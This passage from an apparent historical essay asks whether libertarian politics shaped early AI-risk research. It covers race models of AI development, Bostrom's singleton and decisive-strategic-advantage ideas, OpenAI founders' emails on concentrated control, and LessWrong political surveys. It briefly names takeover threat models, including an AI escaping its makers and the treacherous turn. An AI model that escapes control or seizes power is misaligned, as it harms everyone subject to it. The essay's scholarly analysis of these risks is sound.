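Suppose that the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower would undercut. If the leader chose 0.4, both options would be worth 0.2 to the follower, and it would have no reason to undercut. The leader therefore settles on 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1 and the teams' skills stay the same, the safety level falls to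 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With the same skills and enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

The paper also covers what happens if there are more teams, or if they know less. Its authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If μ and *e* are both 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

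| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams make things worse in both rows. When the teams know everything, this is because the top two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams competing alone, and a leader that is only slightly ahead can take little care without losing its lead.

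"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that a race is always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because no team can then see that a rival is close behind. An outsider who published reliable rankings of the teams could therefore increase the danger.

The rule that more teams means more risk has an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks. When skill also matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

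Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology and encouraging groups to merge. Merging looks like an improvement in their model because it leaves fewer racers. The only harm they count is the chance of an AI disaster, so a would-be tyrant winning the race with an AI that works perfectly counts as a success. Other people's dread of that result enters only through *e*, as enmity that makes them reckless. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something to reduce and don't discuss whether it might be justified. A team that expects its rival to enslave everyone has good reason to set *e* near 1, and building trust would be bad advice for it.

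The paper is a serious study of race dynamics that keeps the older threat model. It was also written entirely by insiders. MIRI, as Yudkowsky's institute is now called, announced that Shulman had contributed to it while a research fellow there.

Three insiders had finished *Racing to the precipice*, a paper on AI races, by October 2013, but the journal *AI and Society* did not print it until 2016. A count of journal articles by year would therefore make it look like a new paper from the start of the governance boom.

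### Power in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought these ideas to a large public in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. In his terms, a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to take complete control of the world. It could use that advantage to form a singleton. Whether any project gets this far ahead depends largely on how fast AI improves. If an AI goes from human ability to far beyond it within days, the next-best project will probably be too late, but if the process takes decades, rivals have time to catch up by copying and spying.

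Like the singleton, the advantage is neutral. Its holder could be a machine that has escaped its makers or a government whose machine obeys it, and the outcome depends on the holder's goals. An online reading group on LessWrong spent a week on the subject, using Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) as a guide.

Bostrom's remedy for a race is collaboration. *Superintelligence 28*, the group's notes on that part of the book, summarises his case for starting early. Before anybody knows who will lead, each country can accept equal shares because it might lose. Once a leader emerges, that country would have to give something up to share equally. But hardly anyone takes the project seriously early on, when agreement would be easiest. For now, Bostrom proposes that people promote a "common good principle", which says that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity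 and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

The book also proposes the windfall clause, a promise to share profits above a threshold of perhaps a trillion dollars a year. Dafoe's group later took this up as a research project, so in this case at least, an insider had chosen the subject before the governance researchers arrived.

Both proposals concern who benefits from AI, not who controls it. A company could pay the whole world a generous dividend and still decide alone what its machines were for. When Bostrom writes about control, he often wants more of it. He suggests that an international AI project might warrant almost infeasible levels of security, including near-total isolation from the rest of the world. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who reviewed the book in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), took Bostrom to favour heavy regulation, perhaps with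 advanced research restricted to a small group approved by the government. This is a critic's summary, but the position it describes would be unusual for a libertarian.

Miles Brundage, who later joined FHI to work on policy, commented on the collaboration section for the reading group. He agreed with much of it, but objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on low "recalcitrance", meaning that making an AI more intelligent is fairly easy. If it is hard, progress is slower and a sudden, decisive lead is less likely. His objection was about a forecast and didn't depend on political views.

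The timetable in *Superintelligence reading group* roughly reflects the book's balance of topics. In the first 21 weeks, ten topics concern what a machine would want or how people could control it, such as "The treacherous turn" and "Value learning". Four concern the distribution of power or competition between many parties, including a week on the economics of a world full of cheap digital workers. Collaboration does not come up until week 28. *Superintelligence* does discuss power, but readers who wanted to work on the topic it covered at greatest length would have gone into alignment.

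### The fears of OpenAI's founders

According to a LessWrong commenter, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, both read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015. They founded OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. The comment appears under *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the founders' messages, many of which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

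In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a plan to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that required, five people would decide, and he suggested Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

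The founders regarded concentrated power as a danger, though it is hard to read this plan as a serious answer to it, since the plan would have left the most powerful technology in history to five rich men. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote in a draft opening statement that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated". Altman wrote in his version that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few".

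The published statement was milder. The founders invoked "the spirit of liberty" and wrote that AI should extend each person's will and be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied these words on the day of the launch, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them the next day. The copy now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), ends at "as possible", without "safely". The missing word matters because it made safety a limit on how widely the founders meant to spread AI.

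In January 2016, an unnamed correspondent wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever partly agreed. If AI improved very suddenly, he wrote, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to success. Sutskever added that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied, "Yup".

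Musk's worry about Google's DeepMind was more personal. He told Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he wrote that people should ensure that AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person", and said this was why OpenAI was founded.

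Brockman explained the theory behind this in answers he drafted for *Wired* in March. If many agents have about the same capabilities, he wrote, they can keep any one bad actor in check. Of all these writings, this comes closest to Max More's "spontaneous order". The MIT Technology Review article also names Peter Thiel, a prominent libertarian, among OpenAI's backers. Yet the argument led Brockman to think about concentrated private power. At OpenAI, faith in liberty and competition was the stated reason for worrying about that danger, so anyone who says the same faith made people overlook it has to explain the OpenAI case.

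In 2017 the founders' plans for their own company tested this principle. They had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computers and would have to set up a for-profit company to raise the money. In the messages that followed, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly, and that he wanted at least a quarter of the influence on an eventual board of 16.

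Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms. But on 20 September they wrote to him that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* noted that they also questioned whether "political goals" motivated Altman. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over.

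OpenAI chose these messages to defend itself against a lawsuit, and everyone involved had money or status at stake. Anyone trying to beat Google had an obvious reason to describe its success as tyranny. But Sutskever and Brockman had little to gain by provoking their main funder, and their letter contains the clearest account of corporate power concentration in any of these early texts. In it, they name the person who might rule, trace his power to the company's structure, and assume that the AI works.

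The letter also admits that its writers had been "careless" in thinking about "the implications of control", because planning for success had seemed too presumptuous. Four months later, when Brockman listed what OpenAI needed to do, he asked for more effort on safety, arguing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

### How little of the field's work this was

Between them, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong wrote the scholarly texts on power and races, about one every two years. Misalignment was also a central concern for all three. The race paper cites a 2012 article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on how to control an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. That article has 26 pages, compared with six in the journal version of the race paper.

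FHI used its resources similarly. Sandberg writes that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, found that the chapter on AI was getting out of hand, and turned it into *Superintelligence*. A study group discussed the drafts and produced further papers. The institute held AI conferences in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and both of its early AI hires worked on technical safety. Some social research went on nearby, in a programme on the impacts of future technology that began in 2011. It led to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's widely cited claim that automation might put 47% of jobs at risk. But their subject was which jobs machines could do, rather than who would own the machines.

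Before 2016, research on AI and power seems to have lacked people whose job was to find holes in each other's work. Armstrong and colleagues left open whether a rival's victory might be as bad as a disaster, the first question a scholar of dictatorship would have asked. Shulman and Armstrong had a reader's question about corporations in 2011, but wrote only of "teams" in their model two years later. Bostrom's worry that a group could use an obedient machine to seize the world had changed little since 2005, and it still lacked an account of how the group would do it.

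The weak form of the critics' claim therefore holds, since the founders saw the danger but spent little time on it. It is harder to say whether their politics were the reason. Shulman and Armstrong said they put accidents first because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. This is the longtermist reasoning that Torres describes, and it has no particular connection with free markets.

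But the same reasoning should have made them care a great deal about tyranny. They thought a monopoly on AI might lead to permanent totalitarianism, which anyone who counts future generations should find almost as terrible as extinction. They gave it only a sentence, so they must have held some further belief, perhaps that accidents were much more likely or that tyranny was a problem for other scholars. Libertarian distrust of the state would, if anything, have led them to write more about it.

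## Who the new researchers were and how their politics compared

The founders knew that people might use AI for tyranny or war, but they wrote little about it. If libertarian politics were the reason, the people who wrote more about these subjects after 2016 should have had different politics. Most of them worked in one small programme at Oxford, so we can consider them individually.

| Entrant | Training | Route into AI governance | Party allegiance stated in public |
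|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Science and technology studies, then political science | Approached Bostrom in 2016 | |
| Carrick Flynn | Law | Worked with Dafoe at Oxford | Democrat |
| Miles Brundage | Science and technology policy | Took a policy post at FHI | |
| Jade Leung | Engineering | Worked with Dafoe at Oxford | |
| Jeffrey Ding | International relations | Studied China's AI policy at FHI as a doctoral student | |
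| Baobao Zhang | Political science and statistics | Came to Oxford as a Yale doctoral student | |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Political science | Joined as a Yale doctoral student | |
| Ben Garfinkel | Physics, mathematics and philosophy | Joined the Oxford programme as a researcher | |
| Haydn Belfield | Philosophy, politics and economics | Joined CSER at Cambridge | |

Dafoe told the University of Oxford that his programme had brought together political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers. Zhang was one of the political scientists. Her CV on Syracuse University's website lists a first degree in political science and a master's in statistics, both from Yale. She spent 2017–18 at Nuffield College, Oxford, while working on her Yale doctorate, and became an affiliate of Dafoe's centre in 2018.

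Flynn sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress in 2022. This is only weak evidence of his political views when he joined, because it came four years after Dafoe published his agenda. An empty cell in the last column doesn't mean that the person has no political views or has never stated them. A person's degree doesn't show their politics either, since a political scientist who studies arms races may support any party.

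Public remarks like Dafoe's are weak evidence of a researcher's politics. In 2018 he spoke well of free trade and largely blamed Stalin for the failure of early plans to put nuclear technology under international control. A libertarian, a Democrat or a moderate conservative could have said both things. The critics' explanation holds only if the new researchers' politics differed from the insiders', and one declared Democrat is not enough to show that.

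### Dafoe's route from Kurzweil to Bostrom

*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview in which Dafoe explained how he came to the subject. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, assumed he hadn't studied AI as an undergraduate. Dafoe replied that he had been looking at it then, though not during his doctorate.

Dafoe had followed the chess matches between Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue, and had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and prominent transhumanist. One of the book's graphs extends the growth of computing power far into the future and marks when a machine would match a dragonfly, a human being, and all human beings combined. Dafoe called this comparison "hugely problematic", but the graph still convinced him that very powerful computers would probably arrive within a hundred years. He found Kurzweil's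 account of what would happen to society far too optimistic.

Dafoe spent the rest of his undergraduate years looking for a way to study this. He then started a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, because the name sounded broad enough to cover AI and humanity. But the department favoured social constructivism, which explains technology by the ideas and decisions of the people who make it. Dafoe wanted to explain long trends that nobody seemed to have decided on, such as the steady rise in computing power. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he recalled that he was told his question was "technological determinism" and that no serious scholar held that view.

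Dafoe wrote his master's thesis on it anyway, with Japan as one of his cases. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan shut out most of the world and lived as its rulers wished, until Commodore Perry arrived with American warships and demanded trade. The Japanese could choose their own way of life only until a better-armed country objected. Constructivists liked to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe answered that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

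This is the main idea behind race dynamics, and Dafoe had worked it out long before he researched AI. It is odd to attribute it to either side of politics. Libertarians usually value competition because it gives people more choices, whereas in Dafoe's thesis it takes choices away. People on the left often say the same about competition in markets, but his main example was a naval squadron.

At Cornell, Dafoe also met an early form of the critics' argument. In the 2025 interview, he described a complaint people now make about AI companies, that by talking as if AGI were bound to come, the companies discourage citizens from imagining anything else. He identified this as the constructivist position and answered that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of what they can change. So although his training was new to AI risk research, he had rejected the part of it closest to the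 critics.

He then moved to political science, intending to study AI's effect on jobs, but became "distracted" by war and peace between great powers. The subject appealed to him partly because a great-power war might threaten humanity's survival, though he didn't yet know the term "existential risk". He remembers writing his doctorate on great-power politics, but IGCC's *Allan Dafoe*, a page from the University of California institute that gave him a fellowship in 2010–11, describes the dissertation as a study of terrorism deterrence. Afterwards he taught at Yale. Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* lists his subjects there as the causes of peace among liberal states, and reputation and honour as motives for war.

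During this time he kept talking about AI at parties. He often ended by telling people not to worry yet, since machines still couldn't beat humans at Go. He planned to start working on AI once he had tenure. When DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in 2016, he decided he couldn't wait and contacted Bostrom.

Dafoe counts as a newcomer because his first sustained work on AI dates from 2016. He can be seen as a political scientist who brought his discipline's questions with him, but a critic could just as easily call him a product of the founders' culture. A transhumanist book had encouraged his interest in AI when he was an undergraduate, and when he was ready to work on the subject, he went to the field's best-known founder.

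Dafoe also reasoned about ethics much as the insiders did. Speaking to effective altruists in Boston in 2017, he said that a few enormous wars account for most deaths in battle, so people who want to prevent deaths should study those wars even though they are rare. A war that killed everyone would be worse still, because it would also prevent all future lives. Torres blames this kind of reasoning for the field's narrow interests, yet Dafoe used it to argue for studying war between states.

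Dafoe's case suggests that transhumanism can strengthen a person's interest in AI without determining which AI dangers they study. Kurzweil persuaded him that advanced AI was coming, but Dafoe's fears about it seem to have come largely from his later studies of competition between states.

### How libertarian the old community was

The best evidence about the insiders' politics comes from LessWrong, whose members have answered questions on the subject since 2009. The blogger Scott Alexander ran the first survey and reported it in May 2009 in *Survey Results*. He received 166 replies but only 138 readable answers on politics, because some people sent manifestos instead of naming a party. He also sorted many written answers into the nearest category himself.

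Later surveys offered a list of labels with short descriptions. *2011 Survey Results* and *2012 Survey Results* give the figures for those years, and another survey followed in 2014. The percentages below leave out respondents who didn't choose a label, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

| Year | People who chose a label | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic | Conservative |
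|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 138 | 45% | 38% | 12% | 4% |
| 2011 | 1,053 | 33% | 36% | 28% | 3% |
| 2012 | 1,155 | 31% | 37% | 28% | 3% |
| 2014 | 1,456 | 26% | 29% | 40% | 5% |

In 2009 libertarians were the largest group, though not a majority. By 2014 they were about a quarter. The socialist share jumped that year partly because the organisers renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" while keeping its description, which shifted about eight percentage points from liberal to the renamed option. The combined share of liberals and socialists avoids this problem, and it rose from 51% in 2009 to 63% in 2011, 65% in 2012 and 69% in 2014. So the community had moved well to the left before the new research groups appeared.

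The libertarian share could fall without anyone changing their mind. The number of libertarians who answered rose from 62 in 2009 to 352 in 2011 and 379 in 2014, but the number of liberals and socialists rose much faster, from 70 to 666 and then to 1,001. One commenter on the 2011 results reported that people who had been in the community longest were more likely to be libertarian, and guessed that this was because LessWrong had started on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog with a fairly libertarian readership. This looks like turnover, although volunteers who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. The trend also didn't last, as the libertarian share was 34% in 2022 and 25% in 2023.

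"Libertarian" also covered a wide range of views. On a longer list of labels in the 2014 survey, 192 people chose "left-libertarian" and 164 chose plain "libertarian". Only 26 respondents belonged to the American Libertarian Party, compared with 221 registered Democrats. On a scale from 1 (taxes should be lower) to 5 (taxes should be higher), the average answer was 3.14, just on the side of higher taxes. Support for a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, averaged 3.94 out of 5.

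The critics' description therefore fits LessWrong much better in 2009 than in 2014. They could fairly reply that they were describing the founders, while the surveys covered the founders' readers. Only 43 of the 1,090 people who answered in 2011 worked in AI, and such a survey can't show how a few dozen professionals voted. The earliest readers were presumably closest to the founders in outlook, and they were the most libertarian. Surveys of effective altruists have also found far more people on the left than libertarians, but the most useful ones date from 2017 or later, too late to describe the field before it changed.

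Even so, the reader surveys make the libertarian explanation harder to believe. By 2011, liberals and socialists already outnumbered libertarians on LessWrong by nearly two to one, yet misaligned machines remained the site's main AI topic. If people on the left tend to worry about power, the site should have been debating monopolies and police states by then.

### Whether libertarians worried more about misaligned AI

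In the same surveys, worry about misaligned AI hardly changed as the libertarians' share fell. If libertarian politics made people focus on misalignment, that worry should have fallen too. In 2011, 16.5% of respondents picked "unfriendly AI", LessWrong's older name for misaligned AI, as the catastrophe they feared most. The figure was 16.2% in 2014 and 17.2% in 2016.

The commenter who studied the 2011 data also looked at individuals, measuring how attached 822 people were to the community by how long they had been there, how many points other users had given them, and how much they had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays. More attached members were more likely to be libertarian and more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest risk. When the commenter dropped length of membership and kept the other two measures, more attached members were still more likely to name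 unfriendly AI, but they weren't noticeably more libertarian.

In 2014 the organisers asked people to rate MIRI's mission from 1 to 5 and published how the ratings correlated with other opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link. Approval of MIRI's mission had a correlation of 0.29 with believing that someone alive today will reach the age of 1,000, 0.22 with believing that doctors will one day revive people whose bodies were frozen after death, and only 0.11 with supporting a basic income. The list of correlations with approval goes down to about 0.10 and doesn't include views on taxes or the minimum wage.

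None of these links is strong, since even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of the differences between people. But support for alignment research correlated much more strongly with transhumanist beliefs than with economic views. This favours the transhumanist version of the critics' claim over the libertarian one, at least among people who already read LessWrong.

But people who approve of MIRI can still worry about the dangers of wealth and power. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), 3,083 people took the next survey between 24 March and 1 May, more than a year before Dafoe drafted his agenda. Respondents had to pick two answers to a question about what would worry them most if machines ended almost all employment. The most popular answer, with 1,066 votes, was that the rich would take all the resources and leave everyone else in poverty. Only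 416 people chose the answer that machines wouldn't need us and would let us starve or get rid of us.

That question was about jobs, so the answers don't rank all the dangers of AI, but they do show that many of the founders' own readers worried about who would own the machines. Those readers couldn't express this worry in the survey's main question about catastrophes, which asked what was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100 and listed AI only as "unfriendly AI". No option covered a permanent dictatorship with obedient machines, because a dictator might leave nearly everyone alive.

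### Discipline as an alternative to politics

A simpler explanation for the new subjects is that people study what they were trained to study. Dafoe was a scholar of war before he worked on AI, and that background can explain why he wrote more about states than about firms in his agenda, without reference to his politics.

In the 2018 interview, Dafoe also advised newcomers to look at the whole range of questions and choose one that suited their background and interests, rather than search for the single most neglected problem. A historian could write about past attempts to control dangerous technology, an economist could model a race, and a philosopher could work on ethics. If a field grows this way, its choice of subjects will largely depend on what its recruits studied. Economists who took up AI elsewhere also chose subjects from their own discipline. Dafoe mentioned Daron Acemoglu and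 Charles Jones, who were working on economic growth, unemployment and the loss of jobs to machines.

Dafoe's remarks on Vladimir Putin show what a scholar of war could add. In 2017 Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the news media repeated it widely. Dafoe pointed out that Putin was speaking off the cuff to students about their science projects, and that he had also promised to share Russia's AI with other countries. But the remark could do harm even if Putin didn't mean much by it. If American generals think AI has little military value but believe Russia thinks otherwise, they have to worry about the risks Russia might take, and may start a programme of their own to be safe. Russia could then take that programme as proof that AI matters. An arms race can begin this way even if neither side wants one, so people who talk loosely about a race may help to start it.

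Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model leaves this out, because its teams are racing from the start and their enmity is fixed. Scholars of international relations have long studied how states misread each other. Dafoe's improvement on the model came from that tradition, and it is neither left-wing nor libertarian.

His group also read about the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. The American Acheson–Lilienthal Report tried to identify the steps in nuclear production that are dangerous in themselves, so that an international body could control only those steps. Dafoe doubted that this would work for AI, because people can often turn a system built for useful work to a dangerous purpose. His training mattered less here, because Shulman and Armstrong, neither of them a professional scholar of arms control, had already seen in 2011 that AI would be harder to inspect than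 nuclear weapons.

Insiders without the relevant training had found several of the subjects before the specialists arrived. This is the first difficulty for the view that researchers' disciplines explain what they study. Specialists could make the arguments better, but insiders had already noticed that states might race to develop AI.

Academic discipline also doesn't explain the timing. There were plenty of scholars of war in 2010, and at least one of them, Dafoe, was already fascinated by AI, but he didn't start working on its governance until 2016. He said that nearly all the political scientists he spoke to thought the work important, but that many in the profession prefer statistics and experiments, which are hard to apply to the future. He also thought AI governance lagged about two years behind AI safety because AI researchers saw the problem first, while social scientists were further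 from the technology. If he is right, academic habits kept these subjects out of AI risk research for a while, regardless of anyone's politics.

People's politics may also influence which discipline they choose. Someone might study competition law because they hate monopolies, for example. Dafoe left Cornell's programme because he couldn't ask the question he cared about there, so his interest came before his discipline. To separate the effects of politics and training, we would have to compare scholars with the same training but different politics and see whether they chose the same AI subjects. That is impossible with nine people, only one of whom has a known party allegiance.

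The explanation works best for Dafoe, Zhang, Ding and Zwetsloot, who had all studied politics between or within states. It works badly for Garfinkel, who had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy, and for Leung, who had trained as an engineer. Dafoe said that capable people from other backgrounds could retrain within a year. Leung's degree doesn't explain why she left engineering to study how governments might control AI, so either she was already interested in the question or somebody persuaded her that it mattered.

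## How much was new people and how much was changed minds

Anyone who persuaded newcomers such as Leung that governance mattered probably already worked on AI risk. That would count against the critics, because if they were right, people already in the field should have carried on much as before while people with different politics brought in the new subjects. Five insiders make a fair test: Nick Bostrom; Eliezer Yudkowsky; Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charitable funder Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI until 2015 and then worked for Karnofsky.

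### Bostrom's second problem

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) asked whether AI developers should publish their code and discoveries. He judged openness by its effect on two problems that he called "paramount". The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions those systems empower use them for the common good. The political problem is very close to the problem of power concentration, and Bostrom ranked it equally with the control problem.

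Sharing algorithms eases one of the two problems but worsens the other. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them stay near the front, and no single one is likely to monopolise the benefits. But a leader with rivals close behind can't stop to make its system safe. In a set of slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom (2017) guessed that the leader might be a couple of years ahead in a secretive world and a few months ahead in an open one. If the safety work took six months once the AI was otherwise finished, a leader with a two-year lead could complete it before rivals caught up, but one with a three-month lead couldn't.

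He also considered who would win. If algorithms are free to all, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, so influence after AI would roughly follow existing wealth and power. If algorithms are secret, a lucky discovery could put one corporation or a small laboratory in charge. Yet secrecy also helps large organisations, and Bostrom used a small model to explain why. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher comes across any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, the chances of having all the ideas are:

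lone researcher: *p*^*k*, where *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

group of *n* researchers who share everything: *q*^*k*, where *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. In an invented example, a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in time, so ten researchers together have a 65% chance. The group is then 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the individual if one idea is missing, and about 276 times as likely if three are. Under secrecy, everyone has to find every idea for themselves, which favours big companies and national projects. Openness may leave only one idea to find, which gives "a guy in a garage" a better chance. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and concluded that nobody could yet tell which effect would be larger.

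Shulman and Armstrong had left companies out of their 2011 analysis. Five years later, Bostrom included corporations among the groups that might take control of the future. But he wasn't very worried about what people might do with weaker AI. He mentioned that oppressive regimes could use facial recognition and data mining against dissidents, but weighed this against the hope that better surveillance would reduce crime and terrorism. He concluded that faster progress would probably be good for the world in the near and medium term.

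Bostrom was giving an old concern more room, not changing his mind. He had written about singletons since 2005, and he referred his readers to *Superintelligence* for the two problems. In the 2017 slides, he said that to make a good outcome as likely as possible, people should solve intelligence, scalable control and the "AI governance problem". He then listed 11 technical research topics, including "corrigibility" (building an AI that lets people correct it), but gave no such list for governance and spent most of the remaining slides on openness. At the start of 2017, he seems to have thought that governance was a major problem and that he had no research programme for it.

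*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), which Bostrom wrote with two newcomers to the field, Dafoe and Flynn, is the fullest evidence of a change in his views. It sets out what governments and others should want from policy if superintelligence were on its way. The three kept revising the paper, and version 4.3 dates from 2018, so it is better evidence of what Bostrom was willing to endorse by then than of what he believed in 2016.

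Bostrom and his co-authors tried to reach conclusions that people of any politics could use. They ask, for example, how the special circumstances of superintelligence, *Y*, should change the weight *X* that someone currently gives economic equality among the aims of policy, and they write the new weight as *f*_*Y*(*X*). A socialist and a libertarian start from different values of *X* and will still disagree afterwards, but they can agree about the direction of change if the circumstances give both of them a reason to raise it. The authors call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical picture of a map with an arrow at every point.

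They apply it to power by distinguishing "concentration", in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, from "permutation", in which the ranking changes and today's powerful people lose their places. They describe several ways in which superintelligence could bring these about:

- Income from capital is less evenly spread than income from wages, so machines that replace workers would widen inequality.
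- Whoever builds the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- Fast, unpredictable change would ruin some firms and make others rich.
- Automated police and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without the support of wider elites or the public.

The last of these, the story of the president with the mechanical police force, begins to explain how a small group could hold on to power, which Bostrom's earlier writing had not done. The paper cites Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, and Horowitz, all political scientists, for this. One would expect such references from Dafoe, but nobody can tell from a jointly written paragraph whether Bostrom had changed his mind or had simply agreed to an argument that Dafoe brought.

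Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for spreading power as well as money. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own. Since nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, most people should favour an arrangement that guarantees everyone some power. Such an arrangement goes further than the windfall clause, which would give people money but no power.

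Bostrom's earlier views persist in the wish for "conditional stabilization", the ability to set up a singleton or a system of intensive global surveillance in time if the world would otherwise destroy itself through a failure to coordinate. A critic on the left could complain that the paper treats permutation as something to limit. If everyone swapped places at random, people who start out poor would gain on average, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

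### What the other four did

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his views had moved "fairly dramatically" over several years. He had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously, "particularly the value alignment problem", and to think better of the ideas and people around effective altruism. He had at first assumed that the experts had good reasons not to worry, and thought one might be the difference between a tool, which only gives people information, and an agent, which acts on its own. He gave up that assumption as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico.

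The insider who best explained how his views changed had become more concerned about misalignment in the year governance research began to grow. *Killer Robots and the Many Ways in Which AI Could Go Wrong*, an online article, quotes his view that misuse scenarios shouldn't dominate thinking about AI any more than they do for other powerful technologies, although it was worth asking how to lay the groundwork for avoiding them. This resembles the weak form of the critics' claim, since he saw the danger and ranked it lower. But the reason he gave was a comparison with other technologies, not trust in markets.

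His colleague Daniel Dewey went further. Dewey was one of the two technical safety researchers FHI hired in 2011 and 2012, and by this time he worked for Open Philanthropy. He began *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, with "strategic risks", which arise from how powerful actors react to the prospect of transformative AI and how they choose to use it. He put these first because he thought the community had historically paid them less attention. Dewey was therefore an insider with a technical background who added a subject.

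Muehlhauser moved further from alignment. In 2014, while at MIRI, he argued that safety work might be harder to divide among many people than other AI research. By 2017 he was writing about how much the Industrial Revolution had changed human life. By then he and Dafoe had also supplied the definition of "AI strategy" that FHI's recruiter used, which covered the political, economic and military sides of the arrival of advanced AI. He changed subjects when he changed employers, so his new job explains the shift about as well as a new opinion would.

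The evidence about Tegmark's views comes from group statements. His institute had already warned in 2015 that autonomous weapons could start an arms race. In January 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI, without supporting arguments. One is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. A third is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation, which is nearly the same as Bostrom's common good principle from 2014. Because many people helped choose the wording, the principles are better evidence of what Tegmark's circle could agree on than of any change in his own beliefs.

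Viktoriya Krakovna, another founder of the institute, was more direct. In *Clopen AI* (2016), she wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. She kept working on technical safety. She could take the concentration of power seriously without researching it, and a count of research papers would not show that concern.

Yudkowsky shows the least change. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor told a conference of effective altruists about a project MIRI had started in 2016. For this project, MIRI assumed that future general AI would share many qualities with the machine-learning systems of the day, and studied how to make such systems reliably act as people intend. MIRI had changed its assumptions about the technology but kept its threat model. In an October 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people should expect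 no clear warning before AGI arrives. MIRI's project doesn't establish what Yudkowsky, its founder, thought about dictators, but nothing here suggests that he had begun studying them.

| Insider | Main work on AI before 2016 | Main work on AI in 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Controlling superintelligence, with some work on races and singletons | The same, with much more on governance | Added a subject |
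| Karnofsky | Assessing whether AI risk deserved funding, at first with doubts | AI risk as a funding priority, above all misalignment | Changed subject, towards misalignment |
| Muehlhauser | Running an alignment institute | AI strategy | Changed subject |
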